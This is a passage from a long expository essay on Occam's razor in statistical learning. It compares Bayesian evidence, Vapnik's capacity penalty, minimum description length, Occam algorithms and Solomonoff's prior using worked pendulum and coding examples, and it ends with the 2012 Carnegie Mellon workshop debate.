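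The same thing happens with the pendulums. With prior widths of 10 seconds for the level, 1 for the slope, and then 0.3, 0.1, 0.03, 0.01 and so on for the higher-order coefficients, the evidence relative to the line is 4.2 for the parabola, 5.1 for the cubic, 5.0 for degree four and 4.9 for every higher degree. The polynomial of degree nine has ten coefficients for ten measurements, yet its typical distance from the true law is 0.07 seconds, slightly less than the parabola's 0.08. The narrow priors hold the higher-order coefficients near zero, so the curve does not swing widely between the points. These widths suit a smooth law, and a jagged one would need different widths.

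Rasmussen and Ghahramani conclude that the razor still applies, but to the complexity of functions rather than the number of parameters. In a model with 200 frequencies, they varied how quickly the prior widths shrank as frequency increased. The evidence peaked at an intermediate rate, so it penalized priors that allowed functions too rough for the data. MacKay had already found something similar with curves built from many bell-shaped bumps of fixed width. Adding more bumps did not lower the evidence, because the extra bumps produced no significantly new curves.

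This supports simplicity more than it supports parameter counting. Bayesians have concluded, as Vapnik did from the digit machines, that a model can have a huge number of parameters and little effective freedom. The narrow priors restrict the model's freedom, as the wide margin does for a support vector machine. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in an exchange published as *David MacKay and Occam's Razor* (2011), almost always wants a bigger model than the one in use, and adds that "bigger models need bigger prior distributions".

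### Vapnik's criticism of Bayesian inference

Despite this agreement, Vapnik rejects Bayesian inference as a general theory of learning. His main objection is that, strictly speaking, it applies only if the learner's set of functions contains the true one. The pendulum law is not a polynomial, so every polynomial has zero probability of being the true law. Bayes's rule multiplies that probability by a factor that depends on the data, so it stays zero. Vapnik considers a possibly inaccurate prior a less serious problem, because the prior's influence fades as data accumulate.

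Advocates of the Bayesian approach reply that it also works when the true function is outside the set of candidates. Vapnik accepts that it sometimes does, because if the errors are normal, finding the most probable curve means minimizing the training error plus a term that depends on the prior, which is regularization. Choosing the prior therefore controls capacity, but a person makes that choice. Vapnik calls this a "human-machine procedure" and contrasts it with structural risk minimization, a purely mechanical method that needs only a rough ordering of the functions by usefulness.

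The objection has some force. MacKay proves that the evidence cannot systematically favour a false model over the true one, but the proof assumes that the true model is among the candidates. MacKay acknowledges that if all the candidates are poor, the evidence may not pick the one that predicts best. In one demonstration with 37 data points from a curve with sharp corners, the polynomial with the highest evidence had 38 coefficients, more than the number of points.

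MacKay regards such failures as useful because they show that the assumptions are wrong. On the same data, the best model built from splines, which are flexible smooth curves, had about 10^18 times as much evidence as the best polynomial. The evidence can show that polynomials are a bad choice, but only if somebody thinks to include a better class. A Bayesian can also drop the claim that any candidate is literally true and treat the evidence as a measure of how well each model predicted the data. The zero probabilities are then harmless, but the calculation no longer gives the probability that a law is true.

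Vapnik's contrast between human and mechanical methods is weaker, because someone also has to choose the ordering in structural risk minimization, and its practical version includes constants that Vapnik set by judgement.

### A capacity penalty for curve fitting

To choose a degree, Vapnik divides the training error by a number below one that shrinks as capacity grows. The proven version is too pessimistic for small samples. It allows the VC dimension of the squared errors to be up to 9.34 times the number of coefficients, and it multiplies the capacity term by four. With these constants, a guarantee for the parabola would need at least about 540 measurements.

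In practice, Vapnik and his co-authors Vladimir Cherkassky and Filip Mulier use the number of coefficients k as the VC dimension and drop the factor of four:

estimated risk = (S/N) / (1 − √(p − p ln p + ln N/(2N))), where p = k/N

If the expression under the root reaches 1, the estimate is infinite and the degree is ruled out. For ten measurements, the training error is multiplied by 5.0 for the line, 8.4 for the parabola, 16 for the cubic and 52 for degree four, and higher degrees are ruled out. Going from line to parabola halves the training error but raises the multiplier by a factor of only 1.7, so the formula favors the parabola. The parabola's estimated risk is 0.43, more than four times its true expected squared error of 0.10, which includes the timing noise. As with the digit machines, the formula is useful for ranking models but does not reliably predict their error.

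This formula depends on the model only through k, so it counts parameters just as BIC does. Vapnik's method and the razor differ only when capacity and parameter count differ, which can happen even with polynomials. Suppose the learner may use at most m terms but can choose their powers freely, so that 3 + 2x^50 − x^1000 counts as a three-term polynomial. Marek Karpinski and Thorsten Werther proved that the VC dimension of this class lies between 3m and 4m + 3. With three terms it is therefore between 9 and 15, whereas the parabola, which also has three terms, has a VC dimension of only 3 because its powers are fixed.

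With sine waves in place of powers, letting the learner select features can make the capacity infinite. Sums of waves with whole-number frequencies up to a fixed limit have a finite VC dimension. If the learner may use only one wave but can choose any frequency, the VC dimension is infinite, because this class includes the one-parameter sine rules. Vapnik advises fixing a structure of classes with bounded capacity before selecting features, since counting the selected features afterwards does not limit capacity.

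### Which criterion selects better?

In a 1996 comparison, Cherkassky, Mulier and Vapnik found that the capacity formula gave more reliable predictions than several classical criteria. Chris Wallace repeated the study in *On the Selection of the Order of a Polynomial Model* (1997) and added the message-length method, which chooses the polynomial that gives the shortest description of the coefficients, the noise level and the data. MacKay shows that the bits needed for the coefficients nearly equal the logarithm of the Occam factor, so testing this method is close to testing Bayesian evidence.

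Wallace generated 1,000 data sets for each combination of target curve, sample size and noise level. He used each criterion to choose from the same polynomials, of degree 20 at most, without supplying the noise level. The table gives the average squared error of the chosen polynomials. "Akaike" is the finite prediction error, Akaike's earlier criterion, which multiplies S by (1 + p)/(1 − p). "GCV" is generalized cross-validation, which divides S by (1 − p)².

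| Target and sample | Message length | Capacity formula | Akaike | GCV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared sine, 10 points | 0.19 | 3.50 | 15.8 | 13.1 |
| Squared sine, 30 points | 0.019 | 0.23 | 1.19 | 0.67 |
| Squared sine, 100 points, heavy noise | 0.158 | 0.141 | 3.27 | 3.14 |
| Curve with a jump, 50 points | 0.048 | 2.65 | 4.36 | 4.04 |
| Logarithm, 300 points | 0.0013 | 0.0012 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 |

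The noise was twice the curve's typical height in the third row and a tenth of it in the others. The capacity formula clearly beat the two classical criteria when data were scarce, which confirms the 1996 result. But message length usually beat the capacity formula, often by a wide margin. With plenty of data, all the methods did well and the classical criteria were slightly ahead.

Averages exaggerate the gap between message length and the capacity formula. For the squared sine with 30 points, the median error was 0.0043 for the capacity formula and 0.0047 for message length, but the worst errors were 92 and 2. Wallace attributes this to the formula occasionally accepting a polynomial that fits the training points but swings far away from them elsewhere. Such a curve needs very precise coefficients, which make its description long and its Occam factor small but do not affect a count of coefficients.

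The pendulums also show why the classical criteria fail. A student who does not know the timing error can use Akaike's earlier criterion, which multiplies S by 2.3 for the cubic and by 19 for degree eight. But S is 0.31 for the cubic and only 0.011 for degree eight, so the criterion is lowest for degree eight. That curve predicts 3.5 seconds for the 1.5-metre pendulum, which is a second too long.

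None of Wallace's targets was a polynomial, so the message-length method won under conditions where, according to Vapnik, Bayesian reasoning does not strictly apply. Wallace found it curious that the capacity formula consistently did better only when the best approximation was a polynomial of degree zero or one, although its theory does not assume that the target is a polynomial. The win doesn't answer Vapnik's logical point, but it suggests that the point matters little for choosing a degree. Wallace was a founder of the message-length method, so the study was not neutral.

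The 2001 textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, by Trevor Hastie, Robert Tibshirani and Jerome Friedman, concluded instead that structural risk minimization "performs poorly overall". It compared the method with AIC and BIC on simulated data with 80 examples and 20 input variables, using each to choose either the number of variables in a linear rule or the number of neighbours in a nearest-neighbour rule. Cherkassky and Ma (2003), in *Comparison of Model Selection for Regression*, attributed the poor result to a loose interpretation of structural risk minimization. In their own tests, the method beat AIC on all data sets and predicted about as well as BIC.

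Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman (2003), in their *Note* on that article, admitted careless errors in the original simulation and said that they had apparently not applied the method in the best way. In later printings of their book, they had already changed the verdict on structural risk minimization (SRM) to "the performance of SRM is mixed". They also complained that Cherkassky and Ma seemed to have written the article largely as a protest against the book.

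Part of the dispute was over how to measure capacity when there are no coefficients to count. A nearest-neighbour rule averages the closest training examples, and its complexity depends on how many it averages. Cherkassky and Ma proposed a new capacity estimate for this case, because a poor estimate can make a good selection method look bad. The simulations therefore test a capacity estimate together with the principle behind it. The studies support using the capacity formula instead of AIC on small samples, but they do not show that capacity is a better guide than BIC or the Occam factor.

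### Cross-validation and evidence as a guide to prediction

Cross-validation avoids measuring complexity. In its leave-one-out form, the student removes one pendulum, fits the curve to the other nine, and records the squared error on the one removed. After doing this for all ten, the student averages the errors and chooses the degree with the lowest average. The results for the pendulums, alongside the other criteria, are as follows. Lower is better except in the two evidence columns, which show how probable each model is relative to the line:

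| Degree | AIC | BIC | Evidence, prior width 10 | Evidence, prior width 1 | Capacity formula | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.5 | 16.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.192 |
| 2 | 11.7 | 12.6 | 0.17 | 1.7 | 0.43 | 0.132 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 12.7 | 0.005 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.130 |
| 4 | 13.1 | 14.6 | 0.00006 | 0.05 | 1.44 | 0.166 |

Leave-one-out cross-validation gives the cubic a tiny advantage over the parabola, as AIC does. The statistician Mervyn Stone showed in 1977 that the two methods make the same choice when there are enough data. Cross-validation needs no prior, noise level or parameter count, so it also works for rules whose capacity nobody can calculate. But its results are noisy. With ten measurements, a difference of 0.002 between two averages is not meaningful, and one badly timed pendulum could reverse it.

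MacKay lists the absence of this noise among the advantages of the evidence, along with not having to set aside data for testing. MacKay also relates the evidence to cross-validation. The evidence is the probability of the first measurement under the prior, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on to the last. Leave-one-out cross-validation, when it scores predictions by their probability, uses only the last factor in this product, averaged over different orders of the data. The evidence also includes the early predictions, which are based on almost no data and depend most on the prior.

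The evidence and the prediction error can rank models differently. In MacKay's *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks* (1992), the evidence correlated well with performance on new data when the models suited the problem. Sanae Lotfi and co-authors argued in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) that the evidence measures how likely the prior was to generate the training data, not how well the trained model will predict new data. They showed that the evidence and predictive performance can be negatively correlated. As a partial remedy, they proposed a conditional evidence, which scores a model's predictions of some of the data after it has learned from the rest.

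In the pendulum example, with the prior width of 10 seconds, the full evidence favours the line by 5.8 to 1, although the parabola is closer to the truth. If both models first learn from the pendulums of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 metres and are scored on the other five, the parabola gives those measurements 3.8 times the probability that the line does. After the first five measurements, the width of the prior hardly affects the predictions, so the score no longer penalises the parabola for the absurd bends its prior allowed. But the score now depends on which measurements the models learn from, as in cross-validation.

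## Codebooks and short descriptions: the defence of simplicity by coding length

In Wallace's polynomial tests, choosing the polynomial with the shortest message usually worked better than choosing by Vapnik's capacity formula. In *The Nature of Statistical Learning Theory*, Vapnik proved a theorem showing that short descriptions can predict well, though the book's second preface criticises Occam's razor.

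### Vapnik's codebook theorem

Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the body measurements of 10,000 people, but only the sender knows which of them are women. Sending the labels one by one takes 10,000 bits. Vapnik supposes they have agreed beforehand on a codebook, a numbered list of tables, each giving a label for every possible set of measurements. The sender finds the table with the fewest mistakes on these people and sends its number and a list of the mistakes.

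With 1,000 tables, the table's number takes 10 bits. If the best table makes 100 mistakes, specifying which 100 of the 10,000 people it mislabels takes 804 bits, and specifying that there are 100 takes about 13 more. The message is 827 bits long. Vapnik divides this length by the number of labels to get what he calls the coefficient of compression, K, which is 0.083 here.

His Theorem 4.3 says that, for more than six examples and a table that mislabels less than half of them, the following holds with probability at least 1 − η:

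true risk < 2(K ln 2 − (ln η)/m)

At 95 percent confidence, the ceiling for this example is 0.115. The second term is tiny for any reasonable sample, so the ceiling depends almost entirely on K. The theorem also covers a nested series of codebooks, each containing all the tables in the previous one and some new ones. The sender then has to identify which codebook the table comes from, and the bits needed to do this count towards K.

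The proof starts from a bound for a finite class of rules, which is the training error plus a term that grows with the logarithm of the number of tables. That logarithm is the length in bits of the table's number in the message. The message also lists the mistakes, which takes at least one bit per mistake when no more than half of the labels are mistakes. This is because there are at least (m/d)^d ways to choose d mistakes among m labels, which is at least 2^d when d is no more than m/2. The length of the message therefore limits both the training error and the logarithmic term.

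The theorem builds on Andrey Kolmogorov's 1965 definition of randomness, in which a string is random if it has no description much shorter than itself. If the sender can use the measurements to compress the labels, the labels are not random and must depend on the measurements. In 1978 Jorma Rissanen turned this idea into the minimum description length (MDL) principle, which chooses the hypothesis that gives the shortest description of the data. Vapnik writes that the theorem "justifies the MDL principle", because minimizing the probability of error requires minimizing K.

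The proof does not justify that last step, since a smaller upper bound on the error does not guarantee a smaller error. Vapnik also considers MDL no better than structural risk minimization, because he obtained the compression bound by loosening the one for finite classes. He describes the loss as small, which is true for a table without mistakes, where the two bounds nearly coincide. But in the example with 100 mistakes, the compression bound is 0.115, about seven times the finite-class bound of 0.016, because each mistake takes about eight bits to list.

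### Building a good codebook

Vapnik considers the need to construct a codebook a weak point of MDL. A codebook has finitely many tables, but most useful function classes have continuous parameters.

A rule with one parameter is easy to encode. For the rule "a man if taller than t", a codebook could contain one table for each millimetre between 140 and 200 centimetres. That makes about 600 tables, so 10 bits are enough to identify one. Rounding t to the nearest millimetre changes the labels only of people whose height is within half a millimetre of t. A rule with 100 weights, rounded to 10 bits each, takes 1,000 bits.

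A good codebook is harder to construct for the digit machines. According to Vapnik, it would need roughly m^h tables, where m is the number of images and h the VC dimension. With 7,300 images and a VC dimension of 101, identifying one table would take about 1,300 bits. Rounding and encoding each of some 10^13 weights separately would take about a hundred trillion bits. Vapnik's capacity bound applies even if nobody constructs the smaller codebook, but the MDL principle requires it. Von Luxburg and colleagues later tried to supply one with their code.

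### A bound for a rule of b bits

A simpler bound counts only the bits needed to write down the rule and leaves the training error as a separate term. Before seeing the data, we give every rule a codeword. No codeword may be the beginning of another, so a reader always knows where one ends. For any such code, the sum of 2^−b over all the rules, where b is the length of a rule's codeword in bits, is at most one. For example, the codewords 0, 10 and 11 give 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1.

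For a single rule chosen before the data, the probability that the true risk exceeds the training error by more than t is at most e^(−2mt²). To cover all the rules at once, divide a total failure probability of δ among them, giving a rule with b bits the share δ·2^−b. The shares add up to at most δ. Setting e^(−2mt²) equal to a rule's share and solving for t gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every rule simultaneously:

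true risk ≤ training error + √( [b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)] / 2m )

For a rule of 1,000 bits, 10,000 examples and 95 percent confidence, the numerator is 693 + 3 = 696. Dividing by 20,000 and taking the square root gives 0.19. The gap for other lengths is as follows:

| Length of the rule | m = 10,000 | m = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| 100 bits | 0.06 | 0.006 |
| 1,000 bits | 0.19 | 0.02 |
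| 10,000 bits | 0.59 | 0.06 |

A sine rule that stores 10,000 arbitrary labels in its parameter needs about 10,000 bits, so the bound gives no useful guarantee for it. In the 2025 continuation of *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg treats such bounds as a special case of structural risk minimization in which every class contains a single rule. The classes then all have the same capacity and differ only in their weights, 2^−b.

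The weights 2^−b behave like a Bayesian prior. PAC-Bayesian bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") replace the code with any prior over the rules. They apply to a learner who picks a rule at random from some distribution, for instance one spread over the thresholds that do well on the data. The term b ln 2 becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between this distribution and the prior, which measures how far the data have narrowed the choice. If the prior spreads t evenly over a range of width 10 and the learner picks evenly from a stretch of width 0.1 inside it, the divergence is ln 100, or 6.6 bits. This is also minus the logarithm of MacKay's Occam factor for those widths.

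This partly answers Vapnik's objection about codebooks, because nobody has to decide in advance how to round the parameters. If a wide range of values works about equally well, the learner needs few bits to describe the parameters. Bounds of this kind have become a standard tool for neural networks.

### Occam algorithms

Computer scientists know the link between short rules and prediction mainly through a 1987 paper by Anselm Blumer, Andrzej Ehrenfeucht, David Haussler and Manfred Warmuth. *Occam's Razor* concerns the learning framework that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. In that framework, the labels contain no noise, some rule in the class is exactly right, and the learner has to find a rule with a small error in a reasonable amount of computing time.

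For many classes of rules, no fast method is known for finding the shortest rule that fits all the examples, and there is probably none. Blumer and colleagues showed that a nearly shortest rule is good enough. They defined an Occam algorithm as one that runs fast and returns a rule that fits every example and is at most s^c·m^α bits long, where s is the length of the true rule, m is the number of examples, c is a constant of at least 1, and α is at least 0 and less than 1.

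The condition on α ensures that the rule compresses the labels. Kearns and Vazirani (1994), in *An Introduction to Computational Learning Theory*, point out that a table of all the examples, which nobody would expect to predict anything, grows in proportion to m. A rule whose length grows more slowly than m eventually becomes too short to store every example.

The proof uses the fact that a rule with a true risk above ε fits all m examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. Multiplying this by the number of candidate rules bounds the probability that any candidate with a risk above ε fits them all. If the candidates can be described in b bits, then with 95 percent confidence, a rule that fits all the examples has a true risk of at most about (b ln 2 + 3)/m.

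If the true rule has 50 bits, c = 1 and α = 1/2, then with 10,000 examples the algorithm may return a rule of up to 5,000 bits, and the ceiling is 0.35. With a million examples, it may return a rule of up to 50,000 bits, but the ceiling falls to 0.035, because the permitted length has grown tenfold while the sample has grown a hundredfold. Kearns and Vazirani call the result a "formal justification of the Occam principle, albeit in a restricted setting".

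### Solomonoff's prior

All these results leave the choice of code open. Ray Solomonoff proposed a universal choice in 1964. Each hypothesis is a computer program, and a program of b bits has weight 2^−b. To predict the next symbol in a binary sequence, one adds up the weights of all the programs whose output begins with the symbols seen so far followed by a 0, does the same for a 1, and compares the two totals. Short programs dominate the prediction unless their output contradicts the data.

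Grünwald (2000), in *Model Selection Based on Minimum Description Length*, illustrates the idea with sequences of 10,000 bits. A one-line program can print 0001 repeated 2,500 times. For a sequence of fair coin tosses, the shortest program will almost certainly contain the whole sequence and print it. Since there are few short programs, the chance of compressing coin tosses by k bits is less than 2^−k.

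The length of the shortest program that produces given data depends on the programming language, but Solomonoff proved that the lengths in any two general-purpose languages differ by at most a constant that does not depend on the data. The constant is roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other.

That constant can still be large compared with a real sample. If it is 1,000 bits, a rule that takes 100 bits in one language may take 1,100 in the other. The gap in the bound then rises from 0.06 to 0.20 with 10,000 examples, but only from 0.006 to 0.02 with a million. Grünwald accepts that the theorem implies little about small data sets. He adds that no program can compute the length of the shortest program for arbitrary data, so practical MDL uses more limited codes.

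*The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* (Keinath-Esmail and Louis, 2025) reports two further problems that philosophers have found. Sterkenburg argued in 2016 that Solomonoff's method presupposes that the data come from a source that is computable in a certain sense, so it cannot justify the razor without an inductive assumption of its own. Sven Neth argued in 2023 that the method cannot handle both practical prediction and the choice of language. The reply that the choice of language hardly matters applies to the ideal method, which nobody can compute, but actual predictions have to come from computable approximations.

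### Giving ugly rules short names

The more general objection is that the bound for b bits does not assume that short codewords belong to simple rules. Suppose the codeword 0 stands for the rule "a woman if weight in grams plus height in millimetres is a prime number". With a one-bit codeword and 10,000 examples, the rule's training error is within 0.014 of its true risk. If the same code gives "a man if taller than 170 centimetres" a codeword of 1,000 bits, the bound on the gap for that rule is 0.19. Both guarantees are correct if somebody fixed the code before seeing the data. The proof needs only that few rules have short codewords, which is true of every code, since at most 2^b rules can have codewords of b bits or fewer.

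Shalizi (2010), in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*, illustrates this point by numbering all possible classification programs in order and considering only those whose number has the form p^(p^p), where p is a prime no larger than the number of examples. Most of these programs are enormously long. For p = 7, the program's number has 695,975 digits. But with 10,000 examples there are only 1,229 such programs, so if one of them fits all the examples, its true risk is almost certainly below about 0.001.

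A defender can reply that these programs do have short descriptions, since "number 7^(7^7)" takes only a few symbols. But Shalizi notes that his argument would work equally well with a random set of numbers of the same size. Programs picked that way have no short description without the list. With the list, 11 bits are enough to name one of them and to obtain the guarantee, but the description is short only because the list is short.

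Shalizi accepts the theorem but rejects the conclusion people draw from it. He thinks Occam's razor is about finding the truth, while the theorem is about prediction. A justification of the razor would have to explain why choosing the simplest theory leads to the truth better than, say, choosing the theory whose statement contains the fewest letters "e". Shalizi favours the philosopher Kevin Kelly's answer, that inquirers who stick to the simplest theory compatible with the evidence reach the truth faster. However, he finds some of the definitions in Kelly's theorems less than compelling.

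The objection is older than Shalizi's note. In 1978, nine years before Blumer and colleagues, the computer scientist Judea Pearl wrote that "no logical argument can possibly connect simplicity with credibility", and held that learning instead requires a small enough set of hypotheses.

### Herrmann's Anti-Occam theorem

In *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor* (2020), the philosopher Daniel Herrmann proves a result very similar to that of Blumer and colleagues for a learner who prefers complex hypotheses. If the original theorem justified Occam's razor, the new one would justify "Anti-Occam's Razor", which contradicts it. The two theorems are consistent, because both say that a learner succeeds by searching a set of hypotheses that is small enough and contains something close to the truth. In an earlier conference abstract, Herrmann calls the second condition a "similarity property" of the hypothesis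 spaces and describes it as the unstated assumption on which the result mostly depends.

Keinath-Esmail and Louis answer that Herrmann left out part of the definition of an Occam algorithm. The permitted length depends on the length of the true rule and is never less than that, so the candidates always include the true rule and no similarity property is necessary. They also object that a "most complex hypothesis" often does not exist, because anyone can lengthen a program without limit by adding instructions that do nothing, and it will still describe the same hypothesis.

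The difference in their first point is real. Suppose the true rule takes 50 bits. A learner who considers every rule of up to 50 bits searches at most 2^50 candidates and is certain to find one that fits. Another learner considers 2^50 rules of 1,000 bits. The guarantee for any rule that fits is the same, but if those rules have nothing to do with the truth, the chance that any of them fits 10,000 labels is about 2^50/2^10,000, so this learner will almost certainly find nothing. To do better, the learner would have to know where among the long rules to look.

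An Occam learner does not need to know the length of the true rule either. Length has a lowest value, so the learner can start with the shortest rules and allow longer ones until something fits. But any numbering of the rules also has a lowest value, including one that puts some very complicated rules first. Keinath-Esmail and Louis concede this and call description length merely a convenient choice. Whatever the order, the learner needs far more data if the true rule is far down the list.

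Herrmann had also complained that the theorem runs in only one direction. In Herrmann's view, showing that Occam algorithms learn is less interesting than showing that whatever can be learned has an Occam algorithm. Raymond Board and Leonard Pitt had proved a partial converse in 1990. It covers classes closed under exception lists, meaning roughly that adding a finite list of exceptions to a rule in the class gives another rule in the class. In their proof, the length of the output depended on the confidence level, a limitation that *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms* (Keinath-Esmail, 2023) removed.

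The converse holds because a learner with a small error can list the few examples it gets wrong and attach them to its rule. The result fits all the data and is still shorter than a full list of labels, as with Vapnik's codebook. The converse therefore means that good predictors allow compression, not that the true rule is simple. Keinath-Esmail and Louis agree with Herrmann that neither direction gives a reason to believe simpler hypotheses. They regard Occam algorithms as practical tools for a learner who knows little about the problem, and treat the remarks about William of Ockham in the 1987 paper as "decorative prose".

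### Prior knowledge and worst-case codes

Defenders of description length have two answers to the charge that the code is arbitrary. One is that a good code expresses what the learner already knows. A statistician who expects smooth curves gives them short codewords, and if the expectation is right, the bound is lower for the curve that matters. This is sensible, but the justification then comes from prior knowledge rather than from simplicity. John Norton, a philosopher of science, draws this conclusion and regards simplicity as a stand-in for background facts about the subject.

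Sterkenburg answers Norton with an argument he traces to Grünwald's "luckiness" principle. If each of a million rules has a 20-bit codeword, the gap in the bound with 1,000 examples is 0.092. A learner can instead pick 1,000 favourites and use the first bit of each codeword to mark whether the rule is a favourite. Favourites then need 11 bits and the others 21, so the gap falls to 0.073 if the chosen rule is a favourite and rises only to 0.094 if it is not. Having favourites can therefore help even a learner who is not sure that the truth is among them.

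The calculation gives the same result for any 1,000 favourites, however complicated they are. It supports having some order of preference among rules, but does not show that simple rules should come first. Sterkenburg is aware of this, and endorses the statement in Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David's textbook that "there is no inherent generalizability difference between hypotheses". He therefore defines simplicity by the capacity of a class of rules, which stays the same when the rules are renamed.

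The other answer uses one code for the whole class instead of naming individual rules. *The Minimum Description Length Principle* (Grünwald, 2007) calls this refined MDL, as opposed to "crude" codes that first name a hypothesis and then its errors. For each possible data set, the code's excess is its length minus the length that the best-fitting member of the class would have given in hindsight. The preferred code has the smallest maximum excess.

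For example, when a coin with unknown bias is tossed twice, the bias that best fits each result gives two heads a probability of 1, two tails a probability of 1, and each mixed result 1/4. These add up to 2.5, but probabilities must add up to 1, so each is divided by 2.5 to give 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. Whatever the result, the corresponding code is log₂ 2.5, or about 1.3 bits, longer than the code based on the best bias in hindsight. Grünwald calls this excess the parametric complexity of the class. For 10,000 tosses it is about 7 bits.

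Renaming has no effect on this number because no single hypothesis has a name. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle*, also by Grünwald, concludes that nothing about the method is arbitrary when a statistician compares a finite number of such classes and the code is well defined for each. The number is also not a count of parameters. In psychology, Stevens's formula, y = ax^b, and Fechner's, y = a ln(x + b), both relate perceived brightness, y, to light intensity, x. Both have two parameters, but Stevens's has the higher parametric complexity because it can fit more patterns of data.

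For many common classes, however, the sum over possible data sets is infinite and the code does not exist. Grünwald then lets the statistician favour some data sets over others, and admits that this brings back some subjectivity. The statistician must also still choose which classes to compare, as in structural risk minimization.

For classification without noise, the parametric complexity is one of Vapnik's measures. The best rule in a class gives a labelling of the sample probability 1 if the class can produce that labelling and 0 if it cannot. The sum of these probabilities over all labellings is therefore the number of labellings the class can produce, which Vapnik and Chervonenkis counted, and the parametric complexity is the logarithm of this number. In this case at least, the version of description length that best withstands the renaming objection is a measure of capacity.

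Like Forster and Sober, Grünwald defends simple models for their predictions and does not claim that the world is simple. He calls MDL a method, "not a statement about how the world works", and says that structural risk minimization rests on the same idea.

### When the shortest description predicts badly

MDL can also fail when none of the candidate models is true. Peter Grünwald and John Langford (2007), in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, constructed a data source on which MDL and Bayesian inference never find the best available rule, however many examples they have.

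In the following version, with numbers chosen for convenience, every example has an infinite list of yes-or-no features, and each feature is a candidate rule. In 60 percent of the examples, the easy ones, all the features match the label. In the other 40 percent, the first feature matches with probability 75 percent, and every other feature is an independent fair coin toss. The first feature therefore has a true risk of 0.1, and the others 0.2. The code gives the first feature a codeword of one bit, and feature number j a codeword only slightly longer than log₂ j bits.

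With 10,000 examples, the first feature makes about 1,000 mistakes, which take about 4,700 bits to list. Among the infinitely many other features, there will be one somewhere around number 2^4000 that happens to match all 4,000 hard examples. Its number takes a little over 4,000 bits to write down, and it has no mistakes to list. MDL therefore selects this feature, although it gets about twice as many new examples wrong. More data only widen the gap between the two descriptions, because the description grows by 0.47 bits per example for the first feature and by about 0.40 for one that matches by chance.

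The model is wrong here because the code for mistakes treats every example as equally likely to be mislabelled, but all the mistakes fall on the hard examples. Grünwald and Langford proved that Bayesian inference with a corresponding prior also remains worse than the best rule, even when it averages over all the rules.

Vapnik's Theorem 4.3 still holds in this example. K is about 0.40, the ceiling is 0.56, and the true risk of 0.2 is below it. But his advice to minimize the probability of error by minimizing K fails. Minimizing the bound for b bits works better with the same codewords. That bound, training error plus gap, is 0.11 for the first feature, 0.37 for the lucky one, and at least 0.2 for every other feature. MDL and the bound differ in how many bits they allow for removing a mistake. MDL uses about four bits for each of the 1,000 mistakes it avoids, which lets it search 2^4000 features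 and find one that fits by luck.

In 2017, Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen proposed a repair that changes this rate of exchange. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models, and a Proposal for Repairing It* raises the probability that each hypothesis gives to the data to a power between 0 and 1. In coding terms, each bit used to encode mistakes then counts as a fraction of a bit. At a power of one half, the first feature in the example above takes about 2,350 bits, and every other feature takes at least about 3,100.

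Their method, SafeBayes, estimates the power from the data by testing how well different values would have predicted each observation from the earlier ones. They tried it on simulated regression problems in which the noise varied from point to point but the model assumed it was constant. As the sample grew, ordinary Bayesian inference moved to worse models with more and more dimensions, despite its built-in Occam factor. SafeBayes chose a smaller power and so penalized complexity more heavily.

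## The 2012 Carnegie Mellon workshop and whether low capacity is a kind of simplicity

Vapnik, Grünwald and several philosophers who study the razor debated the matter in person from 22 to 24 June 2012, at a workshop at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. The philosopher Kevin Kelly organized it and was one of its eleven speakers. The announcement, Error Statistics' *CMU Workshop on Foundations for Ockham's Razor*, asked whether simple theories are only a means to accurate predictions or whether scientists should believe them. Two other speakers, Shalizi and the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo, described the talks on their blogs, and the debate continued on Mayo's, Error Statistics.

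### The case against the razor

Vapnik opened the workshop. According to Error Statistics' *Deviates, Sloths, and Exiles* (2012), he and Cherkassky both contrasted two views of knowledge in their talks. On the classical view, reason leads to a single true theory, and the razor is a principle we can know without evidence. On the view they favoured, models are mental constructs that scientists should judge by their predictions. Cherkassky accepted that this approach often produces "black boxes" that nobody can interpret, and that its models work only as long as new data resemble the training data.

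At the closing round table, Kelly asked each speaker what Ockham's razor is. Vapnik answered first. Shalizi's *Ockham Workshop, Day 3* (2012) reports that he reminded the audience that counting parameters has almost nothing to do with overfitting, and gave support vector machines and boosting as examples. Shalizi believes Vapnik also called the razor at best a primitive approximation to structural risk minimization, but is not at all sure that he understood him. If Vapnik did say this, he made a concession, as he had in 2006 about linear rules, because a primitive approximation to a good method is still of some use.

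Cherkassky went further in a post after the workshop, *Vladimir Cherkassky Responds on Foundations of Simplicity*. He argued that the VC dimension controls generalization and differs from the number of free parameters, so the razor is "not relevant" to inductive inference in statistical learning. Some philosophers had suggested keeping the razor and using the VC dimension as its measure of complexity. Cherkassky called this "semantic game-playing" that "only breeds more confusion". He allowed that the razor might help people discover other kinds of knowledge, such as first principles.

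Cherkassky's premises show only that a razor that counts parameters is the wrong tool. He reaches his broader conclusion by assuming, as Vapnik does, that "entities" means parameters. The philosophers he criticizes reject that assumption, so he needs a reason why low capacity should not count as simplicity, and his post does not give one.

### Grünwald on codes and weather forecasters

Grünwald thought the charge of playing with words was probably aimed at a remark he had made after Cherkassky's talk, and he apologized for putting it unclearly. He explains in *Follow-up on Cherkassky's Comments* that if a class has VC dimension d, then d log n bits are enough to specify any labelling it can give to n known examples, so straight lines have a short code and the sine rules do not. He sees nothing wrong with calling a class "simple" if it has such a short code in the worst case, and he notes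 that codes of this kind usually do not depend on the names people give the hypotheses.

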